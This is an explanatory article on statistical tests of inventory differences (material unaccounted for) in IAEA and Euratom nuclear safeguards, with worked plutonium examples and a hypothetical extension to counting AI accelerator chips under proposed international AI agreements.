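# Statistical tests of inventory differences in nuclear safeguards and their use for AI chip balances

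## What is an inventory difference?

An inventory difference is the gap between what a site should hold according to its records and what people find there when they take stock. Shops and warehouses calculate it routinely and mostly treat it as a cost of doing business. At a nuclear plant, a gap of several kilograms could be an ordinary accumulation of small measurement errors or the removal of enough plutonium for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to verify that states keep to their safeguards agreements, has to distinguish between the two. It calls the gap material unaccounted for (MUF).

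The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, with containment and surveillance (seals and cameras, for example) as complements. It compares the practice to financial accounting and stock control but describes the differences as vast. For example, a bank can state a balance to the cent, but nobody can state to the gram how much plutonium a tank of nitric acid contains. Statisticians have developed a family of tests for that problem. People have only recently begun to ask whether those tests would help with a stock of AI chips, which people can simply count.

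### The balance equation

The calculation compares two quantities. The book inventory is the last physical inventory plus every recorded increase and minus every recorded decrease since then. The physical inventory is the sum of everything on hand, as measured or estimated batch by batch. Subtract the second from the first:

**Inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

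"Receipts" covers every recorded increase, including plutonium that a reactor produces. "Shipments" covers every recorded decrease, including measured waste and radioactive decay. Plutonium-241, for example, has a half-life of about 14 years, so the operator has to write off the small amount that decays in storage. A positive result means that material seems to be missing, and a negative result is an apparent gain.

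A hypothetical plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 195 kg. Its book inventory at the end of the year is 45 kg. The operator stops the process, cleans out the equipment, measures everything and gets 42.8 kg. The inventory difference is 45 − 42.8 = 2.2 kg, but it is impossible to tell from this calculation alone whether anyone took the plutonium.

The equation needs a boundary and two dates. The boundary encloses a material balance area, which may be an entire plant or part of one. The operator must be able to determine each transfer in or out of the area and, when necessary, the stock inside. Key measurement points are places within the area or at its edges where material is in a measurable form, such as an input tank or a storage vault. The two dates are when successive physical inventories are taken, and the time between them is the balance period. One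 period's closing stock is the next one's opening stock, so if the operator underestimates closing stock by 1 kg, the inventory difference will be 1 kg too high for that period and 1 kg too low for the next.

This kind of balance covers only declared material. If a state never declares a second stock, that stock has no account in which a difference could appear. The IAEA treats finding undeclared material as a separate objective and uses other methods for it.

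### Why anyone would count AI chips

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's data center GPUs or Google's TPUs. These chips are expensive and only a few companies can make them, so controlling them is an obvious option for governments that might one day want to limit AI development by treaty. Several groups have drafted such treaties. Because limits on how chips are used are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, the drafts often include ways to track them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states locate existing chips, track new ones from production onward and keep all large concentrations of them in monitored facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight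 proposals for international AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven and production tracking in six.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction to nuclear material accountancy. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pairs chip registries with an agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari also notes that the analogy fails at borders, where detectors can pick up plutonium's radiation but a smuggled accelerator gives off no such signal. If anything, this makes records more important for chips than for plutonium. No chip accounting regime of this kind is known to be operating, so any worked example has to be hypothetical.

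Suppose a warehouse starts the quarter with 1,200 accelerators, receives 350 and ships 230. Its book inventory is then 1,320. Staff count 1,317 on the shelves, so the inventory difference is 3.

So far the calculation is the same as for plutonium, with different units, but the next step has no counterpart for plutonium in solution. In this example, each accelerator carries a unique serial number from the manufacturer, and staff compare the serials on the books with those on the shelves. They find that a clerk scanned one delivered chip twice under slightly different numbers, which added a nonexistent chip to the books. They also find that another chip went back to the manufacturer for repair, but nobody logged the shipment. Both are record errors, because the records were wrong but the physical items were where they should have been. Correcting them changes receipts to 349 and shipments to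 231, which lowers the book inventory to 1,318 and the difference to 1. Staff know the serial number of the remaining chip but can't explain the discrepancy.

A plain count treats all accelerators alike, although a new model may do several times the work of an old one. Writers on AI agreements therefore often count in H100-equivalents, which express an accelerator's computing performance as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues would ban concentrations above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If the missing chip in the warehouse has two and a half times the performance of an H100, the difference is 2.5 H100-equivalents. The choice of performance measure is partly a convention, but it adds no noise to the balance because the same factor applies to a chip in the records and in the physical count.

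Nuclear safeguards have long used a weighted unit, the effective kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight, while uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts at its weight times the square of its enrichment. Ten kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment therefore count as 0.4 effective kilograms.

### Bulk material and countable items

The plant was short by 2.2 kg and the warehouse by 3 chips, and the two gaps call for quite different responses because the IAEA's two forms of material, item and bulk, differ in whether individual units can be identified. Material is in item form as long as it consists of individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies or drums. Liquids, gases and powders are in bulk form. Fuel pellets can be counted, but they are also in bulk form when a plant has a large number of them and does not identify each one. By the same reasoning, accelerators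 are items because they have serial numbers, and a bin of unmarked chips would be bulk material.

The operator of the plutonium plant arrived at 42.8 kg through measurements. For a tank of solution, someone measures the volume and takes a sample, and a laboratory determines the concentration of plutonium in it. The sample may not represent the tank perfectly, the instruments may be slightly miscalibrated, and a radiation count of limited length fluctuates by chance. Similar errors affect the opening stock, the receipts and the shipments, and there is no reason for all of them to cancel.

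There is also holdup, the material that stays behind in pipes, filters and process equipment after the plant shuts down. The operator estimates most of it from models, with larger uncertainties than for ordinary accountancy measurements, and recovers some of it only when workers dismantle the plant. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for accountancy software, states that the balance should be zero under normal operation but never is, because of measurement error.

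A bulk plant whose inventory difference was exactly zero every year would look odd. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as waste discards, that an operator could use to set the difference to any figure it wants if nobody verifies them.

In a store of fuel assemblies, all the material stays in identifiable units that nobody opens, so inspectors can rely on counting the items, identifying them and checking that they are intact. The IAEA expects an inventory difference of zero there. Any other value points to a problem, perhaps an accounting mistake, that somebody should investigate. The agency applies its statistical evaluation of MUF only to bulk areas.

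The agency's definition of measurement error covers errors that come from the measuring process but excludes mistakes, such as a figure copied wrongly. A count of serial-numbered accelerators has almost no measurement error but potentially many mistakes. The nuclear methods' carefully worked-out theory of measurement error therefore leaves out most of the error in a chip warehouse's count.

In a count of items, a difference of zero does not prove that none are missing. Two mistakes can offset each other in a plain count, which is one reason to compare serial numbers as well as totals. The IAEA also lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways to hide a removal. The equivalent for chips would be a dead or counterfeit board with the right label.

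### Loss or no loss

Inspectors ultimately want to know about diversion, the deliberate removal of material from its declared stock or use. The IAEA calls diversion abrupt when a large amount leaves in a single action, and protracted when a series of small removals adds up. Either kind shows in the inventory difference only if the operator reports the closing stock honestly. If an operator removes 2 kg from a container but still reports it as full, the difference does not change, and an inspector has to remeasure the container to discover the theft.

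If the figures have not been falsified, the inspector uses the inventory difference to choose between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, no material was lost and measurement error produced the whole difference. Under the alternative, some material is missing. The usual test fixes a threshold in advance and signals a loss if the difference exceeds it. A signal when nothing is missing is a false alarm, or type I error. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability low, for example at 1 percent, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. A failure to signal when material is missing is a type II error. The probability that the test signals when a loss of a given size has occurred is the detection probability, which statisticians call the power of the test.

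The same terms apply to the warehouse, but the false alarm probability can't be derived from instrument calibration. If an inspector treated any missing chip as a loss, it would be the chance that clerical errors had left at least one chip on the books that was not in the warehouse.

A detection probability means little unless it refers to a loss of a particular size. For nuclear material, the standard size is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses during conversion and manufacture. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection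 time and the two probabilities in 1977. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

The plant that came up 2.2 kg short can serve as an example. Suppose that measurement errors are normally distributed and, on their own, give its inventory difference a standard deviation of 2 kg. That is 1 percent of what the plant receives in a year, in line with the relative uncertainty that the IAEA expects for plutonium reprocessing. A false alarm probability of 1 percent then puts the threshold at about 4.7 kg, so 2.2 kg raises no alarm. If somebody had taken a full significant quantity, the difference would vary around 8 kg instead of zero, and it would exceed the threshold about 95 percent of the time.

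If the plant were four times as large and the relative precision stayed the same, the standard deviation would grow to 8 kg and the threshold to about 18.6 kg, while the significant quantity would remain 8 kg. The bell curves for no loss and for a loss of 8 kg would then overlap so much that the test would catch the loss only about 9 percent of the time. The inspector could catch it half the time by lowering the threshold to 8 kg, but this would cause a false alarm in roughly one out of every six years without a loss.

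## How large a difference can measurement error produce?

The last example assumed a standard deviation of 2 kg for the plutonium plant. A real operator has to calculate this figure from the quality of its instruments and the amount of material it handles. Safeguards specialists use the term sigma-MUF for the standard deviation that the inventory difference would have from measurement error alone. Its size depends heavily on whether each measurement has its own error or many measurements share the same one.

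### Random and systematic error

The calculation usually starts from a multiplicative model of a single measurement:

**measured amount = true amount × (1 + R + S)**

R is the random error and S the systematic error, both as fractions of the true amount. Each comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and its own standard deviation. Each measurement has a new R, but S stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument, according to *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), the manual for Sandia's accountancy software.

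Suppose an operator measures batches of 10 kg. With a random error of 1 percent, the readings scatter by about 0.1 kg around the true amount. A calibration bias of +0.5 percent adds 0.05 kg to every reading. The operator would correct for a known bias, but because its value is unknown, analysts treat it as random too, with a single draw that applies to a whole series of measurements.

Shoman writes that no measurement is completely accurate "except counting", so this model does not apply to a count of serial-numbered chips.

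### Propagating the errors through a balance

Let A be the total receipts for the period, arriving in n₁ equal batches that the operator measures separately. The random and systematic errors have relative standard deviations r₁ and s₁. Each batch contains A/n₁, so its random error has variance (A/n₁)²r₁². The random errors are independent, so their variances add up to A²r₁²/n₁ over the n₁ batches. The systematic error S shifts every batch by the same fraction, so it changes the total by A × S. Its variance is A²s₁², however many batches there are.

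**Variance of receipts = A²(r₁²/n₁ + s₁²)**

*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) gives the equivalent rule for errors in absolute units. In a sum of n measurements, the variance from random errors grows in proportion to n, and the variance from systematic errors grows in proportion to n².

The formula in the documentation from Sandia National Laboratories has no n₁, so it applies the random error once to the period's total, as if the operator had measured a year's receipts in a single measurement. According to a note beneath the formula, users should reduce the error terms by about 1/n when there are several measurements. That reduction is correct for the random variance, but the systematic variance should stay unchanged.

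Shipments work the same way, with a total B, n₂ batches and errors r₂ and s₂. The balance subtracts shipments from receipts, but their variances add, because an error in either can raise or lower the difference.

The two inventories need more care, because the operator may use the same instruments for both. Let C₀ be the opening stock and C₁ the closing stock, with errors r₃ and s₃. The random errors are independent and contribute (C₀² + C₁²)r₃². The systematic error is the same at both dates if nobody has recalibrated in between. It therefore contributes

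C₀²s₃² + C₁²s₃² − 2C₀C₁s₃² = (C₀ − C₁)²s₃²

The negative term on the left comes from the covariance between the two stock measurements. If both stocks are 50 kg and the instrument reads 1 percent high, the operator overstates each by 0.5 kg and the two errors cancel. If the closing stock is 10 kg, the overstatements are 0.5 kg and 0.1 kg, and 0.4 kg of error remains. The errors also don't cancel if the operator recalibrates between the two inventories, because each measurement then has its own bias.

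Putting the parts together gives

**σ² = A²(r₁²/n₁ + s₁²) + B²(r₂²/n₂ + s₂²) + (C₀² + C₁²)r₃² + (C₀ − C₁)²s₃²**

Sigma-MUF is the square root of the variance of MUF. Strictly, A, B and the stocks should be the true amounts, but the operator has to use the measured ones, which makes little difference when the errors are about one percent.

The formula also requires the biases in receipts, shipments and stocks to be independent. If one miscalibrated instrument measured both receipts and shipments, most of its bias would cancel, as it does between equal opening and closing stocks. The biases may not cancel at a reprocessing plant, because it receives plutonium in dissolved spent fuel and may ship it as a powder.

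### A plant that handles 1,000 kg a year

A hypothetical plant receives 1,000 kg of plutonium in 100 batches and ships 1,000 kg in another 100. The receipts have a random error of 1 percent per batch and a systematic error of 0.5 percent. The shipments are in a form that is easier to measure, so their random error is 0.5 percent per batch and their systematic error is 0.2 percent. The opening and closing stocks are 50 kg each, with a random error of 2 percent on each total. Because the stocks are equal, any systematic error they share cancels out.

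| Source of error | Calculation | Standard deviation (kg) | Variance (kg²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipts, random | 10 kg × 1% × √100 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Receipts, systematic | 1,000 kg × 0.5% | 5.0 | 25.00 |
| Shipments, random | 10 kg × 0.5% × √100 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shipments, systematic | 1,000 kg × 0.2% | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Opening stock, random | 50 kg × 2% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Closing stock, random | 50 kg × 2% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
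| Whole balance | √32.25 | 5.7 | 32.25 |

The bias in the receipts accounts for 25 of the 32.25 units of variance. For a single batch, the random error is twice as large as the systematic error, but over 100 batches the random error mostly averages out.

If the operator applied the random errors to the annual totals without dividing by the number of batches, the random part of the receipts would be 10 kg instead of 1 kg. Sigma would be 12.5 kg, more than twice the correct value.

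Splitting the same material into smaller batches, 400 in each direction, would reduce sigma only from 5.68 to 5.60 kg. Recalibrating the instruments for receipts and shipments every quarter could reduce it much more. If each calibration introduced a new, independent bias, the systematic variance would fall from 29 to 7.25 and sigma to 3.2 kg. But if the laboratory used the same slightly wrong reference standard each time, the bias from that standard would remain.

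### The one-period test

An inspector who wants a 5 percent false alarm probability signals a loss when the inventory difference exceeds 1.645σ, because a normally distributed quantity has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations. For this plant, the threshold is 9.3 kg.

If M kilograms are missing, the chance that the difference exceeds the threshold is

**Detection probability = Φ(M/σ − 1.645)**

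where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A loss exactly as large as the threshold has an even chance of detection. For a 95 percent chance, M/σ has to be twice 1.645, or 3.29. The plant would therefore have to lose 18.7 kg before the test became that reliable. It would catch a loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity, only about 41 percent of the time.

Bonner and colleagues round the factor to 3.3 and use it to set a design goal. To detect one significant quantity with 95 percent probability, sigma must be at most the significant quantity divided by 3.3, or about 2.4 kg for plutonium. If the example plant's random and stock errors stayed the same, both of its systematic errors would have to fall to about 0.1 percent to meet the goal.

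A 5 percent false alarm rate means one unfounded alarm per plant every 20 years on average, or one a year across 20 such plants. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, describe thresholds of two to three sigma, which give fewer false alarms but miss more losses. For the example plant, the trade-off looks like this:

| Threshold | False alarm probability | Threshold (kg) | Chance of catching 8 kg | Loss caught 95% of the time (kg) |
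| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.645σ | 5% | 9.3 | 41% | 18.7 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 11.4 | 28% | 20.7 |
| 2.326σ | 1% | 13.2 | 18% | 22.5 |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 17.0 | 6% | 26.4 |

An inspector who also wants to flag unexplained gains has to split the 5 percent false-alarm rate between both ends of the distribution. This raises the threshold to 1.96σ and the loss that the test detects 95 percent of the time to about 3.61σ, or 20.5 kg.

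All these probabilities depend on the difference being roughly normal. Bonner and colleagues justify this by long experience and by the central limit effect, the tendency of a sum of many independent errors to follow a bell curve. The second argument is weaker for a plant like this one. More than three quarters of the variance comes from a single error, the year's bias in the receipt measurements, so the difference will be close to normal only if that bias is.

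### Why large plants do worse

If the plant's throughput doubles to 2,000 kg in each direction and the number of batches doubles to 200, while the stocks stay the same, the combined random variance of receipts and shipments doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. Their combined systematic variance quadruples from 29 to 116. Adding the stocks' variance, which is still 2, gives a total of 120.5, so sigma is 11.0 kg, 1.93 times the old value. The test would then detect an 8 kg loss about 18 percent of the time, and a loss would have to be 36 kg to have a 95 percent chance of detection.

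If all the errors were random, the same expansion would raise sigma only from 1.8 to 2.1 kg. Even at the larger plant, the test would then detect an 8 kg loss 98 percent of the time.

If throughput and the number of batches both quadruple, the standard deviation rises to 21.7 kg, 3.8 times the original figure. The earlier example assumed that a plant four times as large would have four times the standard deviation. That assumption overstates the standard deviation, but only slightly if systematic error dominates.

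Bonner and colleagues give a similar case, a plant with an annual throughput of 100 significant quantities and a sigma of 0.5 percent of throughput. Its sigma is half a significant quantity, which is above the limit. By the formula above, the plant would detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year about 64 percent of the time. Burr and colleagues state that large plants typically can't reach a 95 percent detection probability for a loss of that size over a year. The operator can try to measure better or close the balance more often. Closing it more often leaves less throughput in each period but has drawbacks when a loss is spread over many periods.

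### Where the error figures come from

The example used round numbers for the errors. The main reference for real measurement errors is the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). It lists random and systematic errors for common combinations of method and material, each as the relative standard deviation of a single determination. The values are not legal requirements, but a typical plant laboratory, or an inspector in the field, should be able to achieve them under normal working conditions.

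The first target values date from 1979, when a working group of the European Safeguards Research and Development Association presented a list for chemical analysis to the IAEA and Euratom. The IAEA published its first set in 1993 and used to revise it about once a decade. According to *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024), the 2022 edition is now under continuous review, and a network of more than 100 experts can update or add values when necessary.

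The values differ enormously between materials:

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass on an electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Volume in the accountability tank of a new, large plant | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Sampling of reprocessing input solution | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium content of oxide or nitrate, by titration | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Can of plutonium oxide, by neutron counting | 1% | 0.5% |
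| Clean scrap of mixed uranium-plutonium oxide, by neutron counting | 5% | 2% |
| Plutonium oxide in a glove box, by neutron counting | 10% | 5% |
| Plutonium oxide in a waste drum, by neutron counting | 10% | 5% |

Weighing is rarely a major source of error. Taking a representative sample can be, and errors are far larger for material that is hard to sample. In the list's section on gamma-ray measurements of total mass, only one kind of item has values so far, and the entries for uranium holdup are blank.

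The target values provide a check on whether the example plant's measurement errors were unrealistically large. Suppose the plant receives dissolved spent fuel and ships plutonium oxide. The operator determines the plutonium in an input batch by measuring its volume and density, taking a sample, and measuring the concentration by mass spectrometry. Independent relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so at target quality the input has a random error of 0.37 percent and a systematic error of 0.30 percent. For the oxide, weighing, sampling and titration together give a random error of 0.18 percent and a systematic error of 0.15 percent, if sampling adds no systematic error (the list does not yet give a value for it).

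With these figures, and assuming the same stocks as before and biases that last all year, sigma falls from 5.7 to 3.7 kg. The test would then detect an 8 kg loss about 70 percent of the time. A plant of this size could therefore meet every target for its receipts and shipments and still fall short of the 95 percent detection goal.

The IAEA also has a much cruder set of figures from the 1970s, which give the expected uncertainty of a whole balance for each type of plant. The 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing in the earlier example is one of them. The IAEA acknowledges that it has never revised these figures and that they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago.

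The target values list two errors for each method instead of one overall uncertainty, a choice experts debated when they reviewed the values in 2010. The GUM, the general guide that measurement laboratories follow, is mainly about attaching one reliable uncertainty to one result. Safeguards evaluators argued that they have to add up many results, and that one combined number isn't enough for that.

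The receipts in the example illustrate their point. A random error of 1 percent and a systematic error of 0.5 percent combine to 1.12 percent for a single batch. The error on the year's receipts would be 1.1 kg if the whole 1.12 percent were random and 11.2 kg if it were all systematic. The actual split gives 5.1 kg, which cannot be calculated from the combined figure alone. The reviewers kept the two columns and added a third for the total. Alique, Aregbe and colleagues (2022) later reconciled the two approaches in *Statistical Error Model-based and GUM-based Analysis of Measurement Uncertainties in Nuclear Safeguards*, finding them mathematically equivalent.

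### Estimating errors from paired measurements

Most target values come from records of items that both an operator and an inspector measured. The IAEA has collected these paired measurements for more than 30 years. Its analysts make the first estimates, and outside specialists review them. When there are too few pairs, the specialists can propose provisional values based on experiments or their knowledge of the instrument.

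Nobody knows the true content of the items, and each party usually measures an item only once. Bonner and colleagues explain how a method by the statistician Frank Grubbs can still separate measurement error from real differences between items. If one can contains more plutonium than another, both the operator's and the inspector's readings tend to be higher for it. The covariance between the two sets of readings therefore estimates how much the cans' true contents vary. Subtracting it from the variance of the inspector's readings gives an estimate of the variance of the inspector's random error.

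In their simulated data set, for example, the true contents have a standard deviation of 1 unit and the inspector's random error has a standard deviation of 3 units. Within an inspection, the inspector's readings should have a variance of about 1 + 9 = 10, and their covariance with the operator's readings should be about 1. Subtracting the covariance from the variance leaves about 9, and the square root of 9 is the inspector's standard deviation of 3.

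Systematic error appears as variation between inspections. If the inspector's average reading varies more from one visit to the next than random error and real differences between the items can explain, analysts attribute the excess to changing biases. But each visit gives only one sample of the bias, however many cans the inspector measures, so five inspections give only five data points on the error that matters most for a large plant.

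Bonner and colleagues simulated five inspections of ten items each and found that the estimate of the operator's random error had a relative standard deviation of 8 to 37 percent, depending on the shape of the error distribution. For the operator's systematic error, the figure was about 50 percent in every case. The method can also produce a negative estimate of a variance, which is impossible for a true variance, so analysts use constrained versions. Bonner and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative that can use prior knowledge, such as that the operator's measurements are usually more precise than the inspector's.

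Grubbs' method also doesn't account for falsification. Analysts should therefore apply it only to pairs of operators' and inspectors' figures that show no evidence of falsification, even though a main purpose of comparing those figures is to find falsified data.

The alternative is to calculate the uncertainty step by step from the physics of the instrument, but this tends to miss some sources of error. Burr and colleagues describe a gamma-ray method for measuring uranium enrichment. Such calculations gave random errors of up to about 1 percent for this method, while paired data on drums of uranium oxide gave 2 to 4 percent. Specialists call the unexplained remainder "dark uncertainty". Variations in the thickness of the containers are one possible cause.

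### When sigma itself is wrong

The threshold is a multiple of sigma, so an error in the estimate of sigma changes the false alarm rate. Suppose the inspector of the 1,000 kg plant wants a false alarm probability of 5 percent and sets the threshold at 9.3 kg, assuming that the systematic error of the receipts is 0.5 percent. If that figure is uncertain by 50 percent, the true value could easily be 0.25 or 0.75 percent. At 0.25 percent, the true sigma is 3.7 kg and the false alarm probability is about 0.5 percent. At 0.75 percent, sigma is 8.0 kg and the false alarm probability is 12 percent. The inspector has no direct way of noticing the discrepancy, because with one balance a year it would take decades to estimate the false alarm rate.

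An operator who wanted to hide a loss would benefit from an inflated sigma, which raises the threshold. Inspectors can use the target values as an outside standard and question an operator who reports errors several times as large.

Uncertainty about the size of measurement errors also makes detection probabilities uncertain. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly balances with a loss spread over four consecutive months. Testing each month's difference separately detected the loss 15 percent of the time when the error figures were exactly right. When they let the figures for random error vary by 30 percent and those for systematic error by 50 percent, the 95 percent interval for the detection probability ran from 9 to 41 percent.

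One remedy is to raise the threshold until the false alarm rate is almost certainly low enough. Burr and colleagues calculated this for comparisons of operators' and inspectors' measurements. They assumed the inspector had data from three earlier inspections with ten pairs each, and random and systematic errors were equally large. The usual multiplier of 1.65 then kept the false alarm probability at or below 5 percent in only 38 percent of cases. To be 99 percent sure of staying below 5 percent, the inspector would need a multiplier of 2.94. If the systematic error were four times the random error, the multiplier would have to be 4.23.

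Those multipliers apply to measurements of single items. They don't carry over exactly to a plant, whose sigma combines many sources of error, but they show roughly how much a more cautious threshold lowers the chance of detecting a loss. With a multiplier of 2.94, the threshold for the 1,000 kg plant would rise from 9.3 to 16.7 kg, and the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would drop from 41 to about 6 percent.

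## How do the IAEA and Euratom judge a difference?

An inventory difference passes from the plant's operator to a national or regional authority and then to the IAEA, although the calculations so far assumed a single inspector with a threshold. In the European Union, the regional authority is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors work for the European Commission.

### From the plant to Vienna

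Suppose the plutonium plant that came up 2.2 kg short is in an EU country without nuclear weapons, and its operator takes the physical inventory on 10 March. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets the operator's deadlines. By 29 January, 40 days before the inventory, the operator must tell the European Commission how it will take it. By 9 April, 30 days after the inventory, it must send in the balance, including the material unaccounted for and a list of every batch. It must also report all receipts, shipments and other changes within 15 days of the end of each month, and take inventories no more than 14 months apart.

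The operator of a bulk plant must also test the plant's balance and keep the results and its estimates of random and systematic error. If the Commission asks for an explanation of a report, the operator normally has three weeks to reply. If an incident suggests that material has gone missing, the operator must file a special report without delay.

The Commission passes accounting data on to the IAEA. Outside Euratom, the national authority collects the operators' figures and the state submits them. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the state must report inventory changes within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occur, and the balance within 30 days after a physical inventory.

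IAEA inspectors verify the physical inventory during or soon after the operator's own stocktaking, and the agency matches reported shipments with reported receipts. Its analysts then test whether the inventory difference falls within limits, typically set at two or three sigma on either side of zero, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The example plant has a sigma of 2 kg, so its difference of 2.2 kg is well within either limit.

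The agency sends the state two kinds of letters, both named after paragraph 90 of the standard agreement. A 90(a) statement, usually sent within 60 days of an inspection, lists what the inspectors did, which discrepancies they found and whether these have been resolved. A 90(b) statement gives the agency's conclusions for the whole balance period, including the verified MUF. It is usually due within 60 days of the end of the month in which inspectors verified the inventory, in this case by 30 May. If the MUF is unremarkable, as 2.2 kg is here, the review ends with this statement.

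A difference of 7 kg would be 3.5 sigma. The IAEA defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency in the records or between records and observations. Many discrepancies have innocent explanations, but the IAEA classifies one as a possible anomaly if it involves a significant inventory difference. The 7 kg difference would therefore be in the same category as a refusal to admit inspectors or signs of tampering with their equipment. If nobody can explain the difference, the IAEA may determine that declared material is missing. This would affect its annual conclusion about the state, which goes to its Board of Governors. The Board can act on violations.

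None of these steps is automatic, and the definitions of "discrepancy" and "anomaly" set no time limit for resolving one. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) criticizes the IAEA for leaving anomalies open for years or even decades, as in a dispute over plutonium stuck in equipment at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan.

### The detection goals in force

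The significant quantity for plutonium is still 8 kg, but the IAEA no longer publishes one detection probability that applies everywhere. In the 1970s, its advisory group recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity, with a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent. Today the agency writes internal safeguards approaches for individual states, which can set a required probability of detecting such a diversion within a given time. States without such an approach still fall under the older Safeguards Criteria, which are meant to let the IAEA conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity during the balance period. When inspectors choose items to check, they commonly plan for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent.

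Euratom's accountancy rules require measurements that meet the latest international standards and a balance test that allows for "justified measurement and process uncertainties", but they do not specify a detection probability. In practice Euratom's goals may be similar to the IAEA's, since Lyman reported in 2005 that both worked to the same quantity and time limit.

Euratom's regulation binds companies directly, while the IAEA's agreements bind states. In France, which has nuclear weapons, Euratom's regulation covers civil plants, but the IAEA inspects only what it selects from a list that the government offers. The IAEA looks for removal of material to weapons or unknown purposes, while Euratom is supposed to ensure that material isn't put to any use other than the intended one.

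The IAEA's and Euratom's figures for the same loss may also have opposite signs. In the IAEA's balance a loss is positive, but the European Commission's regulation defines MUF as the difference between the physical and the book inventory, in that order, which makes a loss negative if read literally.

The regulation came into force on 6 July 2025 and replaced one from 2005 (European Commission, 2025). Operators will use the old reporting forms until the new ones apply on 16 October 2028, according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator. The Council of the European Union says the 2005 guidelines also remain in use until the Commission adopts new ones.

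### Why inspectors remeasure

All of this relies on the operator's figures, and the IAEA must consider that the operator may be helping the state divert material. The agency distinguishes two ways to hide a removal. In a diversion into MUF, the operator reports the stock honestly and hopes inspectors will attribute the gap to measurement error. In a diversion into D, the operator falsifies the records by leaving the old figures in place.

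The letter D stands for a statistic that inspectors calculate from their own measurements. They divide the material into strata, groups of similar items, and remeasure a random sample from each. For a stratum of N items, they take the average difference between the operator's figure and their own and multiply it by N:

**D for a stratum = N × average of (operator's value − inspector's value)**

They then add the strata for opening stock and receipts and subtract those for shipments and closing stock, as in the balance equation. Subtracting D from MUF estimates what the inventory difference would have been if the inspector had measured everything.

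Suppose that a plant's closing stock consists of 20 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium according to the records. The book inventory is also 40 kg, so MUF is zero. In fact the operator has emptied four cans, removed 8 kg and refilled them with a powder that looks the same. The inspector remeasures five cans and finds that one of them is a fake. The differences are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 kg, which average 0.4 kg. Multiplied by 20, this suggests that the operator has overstated the closing stock by 8 kg. Closing stock has a minus sign, so D is −8 kg and

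**MUF − D = 0 − (−8) = 8 kg**

The combined statistic is also useful against an operator who uses both methods. If two of the cans are fakes and the operator openly reports another 4 kg as missing, MUF is 4 kg and D is −4 kg on average. Each might pass its own test, but MUF − D still averages 8 kg. The result is noisier, though, because it now contains the inspector's measurement errors and the uncertainty of projecting from a sample.

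In the example, the inspector was lucky to find exactly one fake. With four fakes among 20 cans and a random sample of five, the possible results, ignoring measurement error, are:

| Fakes in the sample | Probability | MUF − D (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28% | 0 |
| 1 | 47% | 8 |
| 2 | 22% | 16 |
| 3 or 4 | 3% | 24 or 32 |

The average is 8 kg, as it should be, but the distribution is a set of separate spikes, one of them at zero, rather than a bell curve. Suppose measurement error alone would give MUF − D a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the false alarm probability is set at 1 percent. The test then catches an 8 kg loss about 72 percent of the time, because 28 percent of samples contain no fake. An analyst who assumed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 kg would expect to catch it practically every time. The choice of cans adds a standard deviation of 6.4 kg, but only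 when the records have been falsified.

*Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that falsification inflates the standard deviations of D and MUF − D and can make their distributions far from normal. Estimates of the chance of detection that ignore this can be "far too optimistic." An inspectorate should therefore calculate that chance separately for each way an operator might falsify the records.

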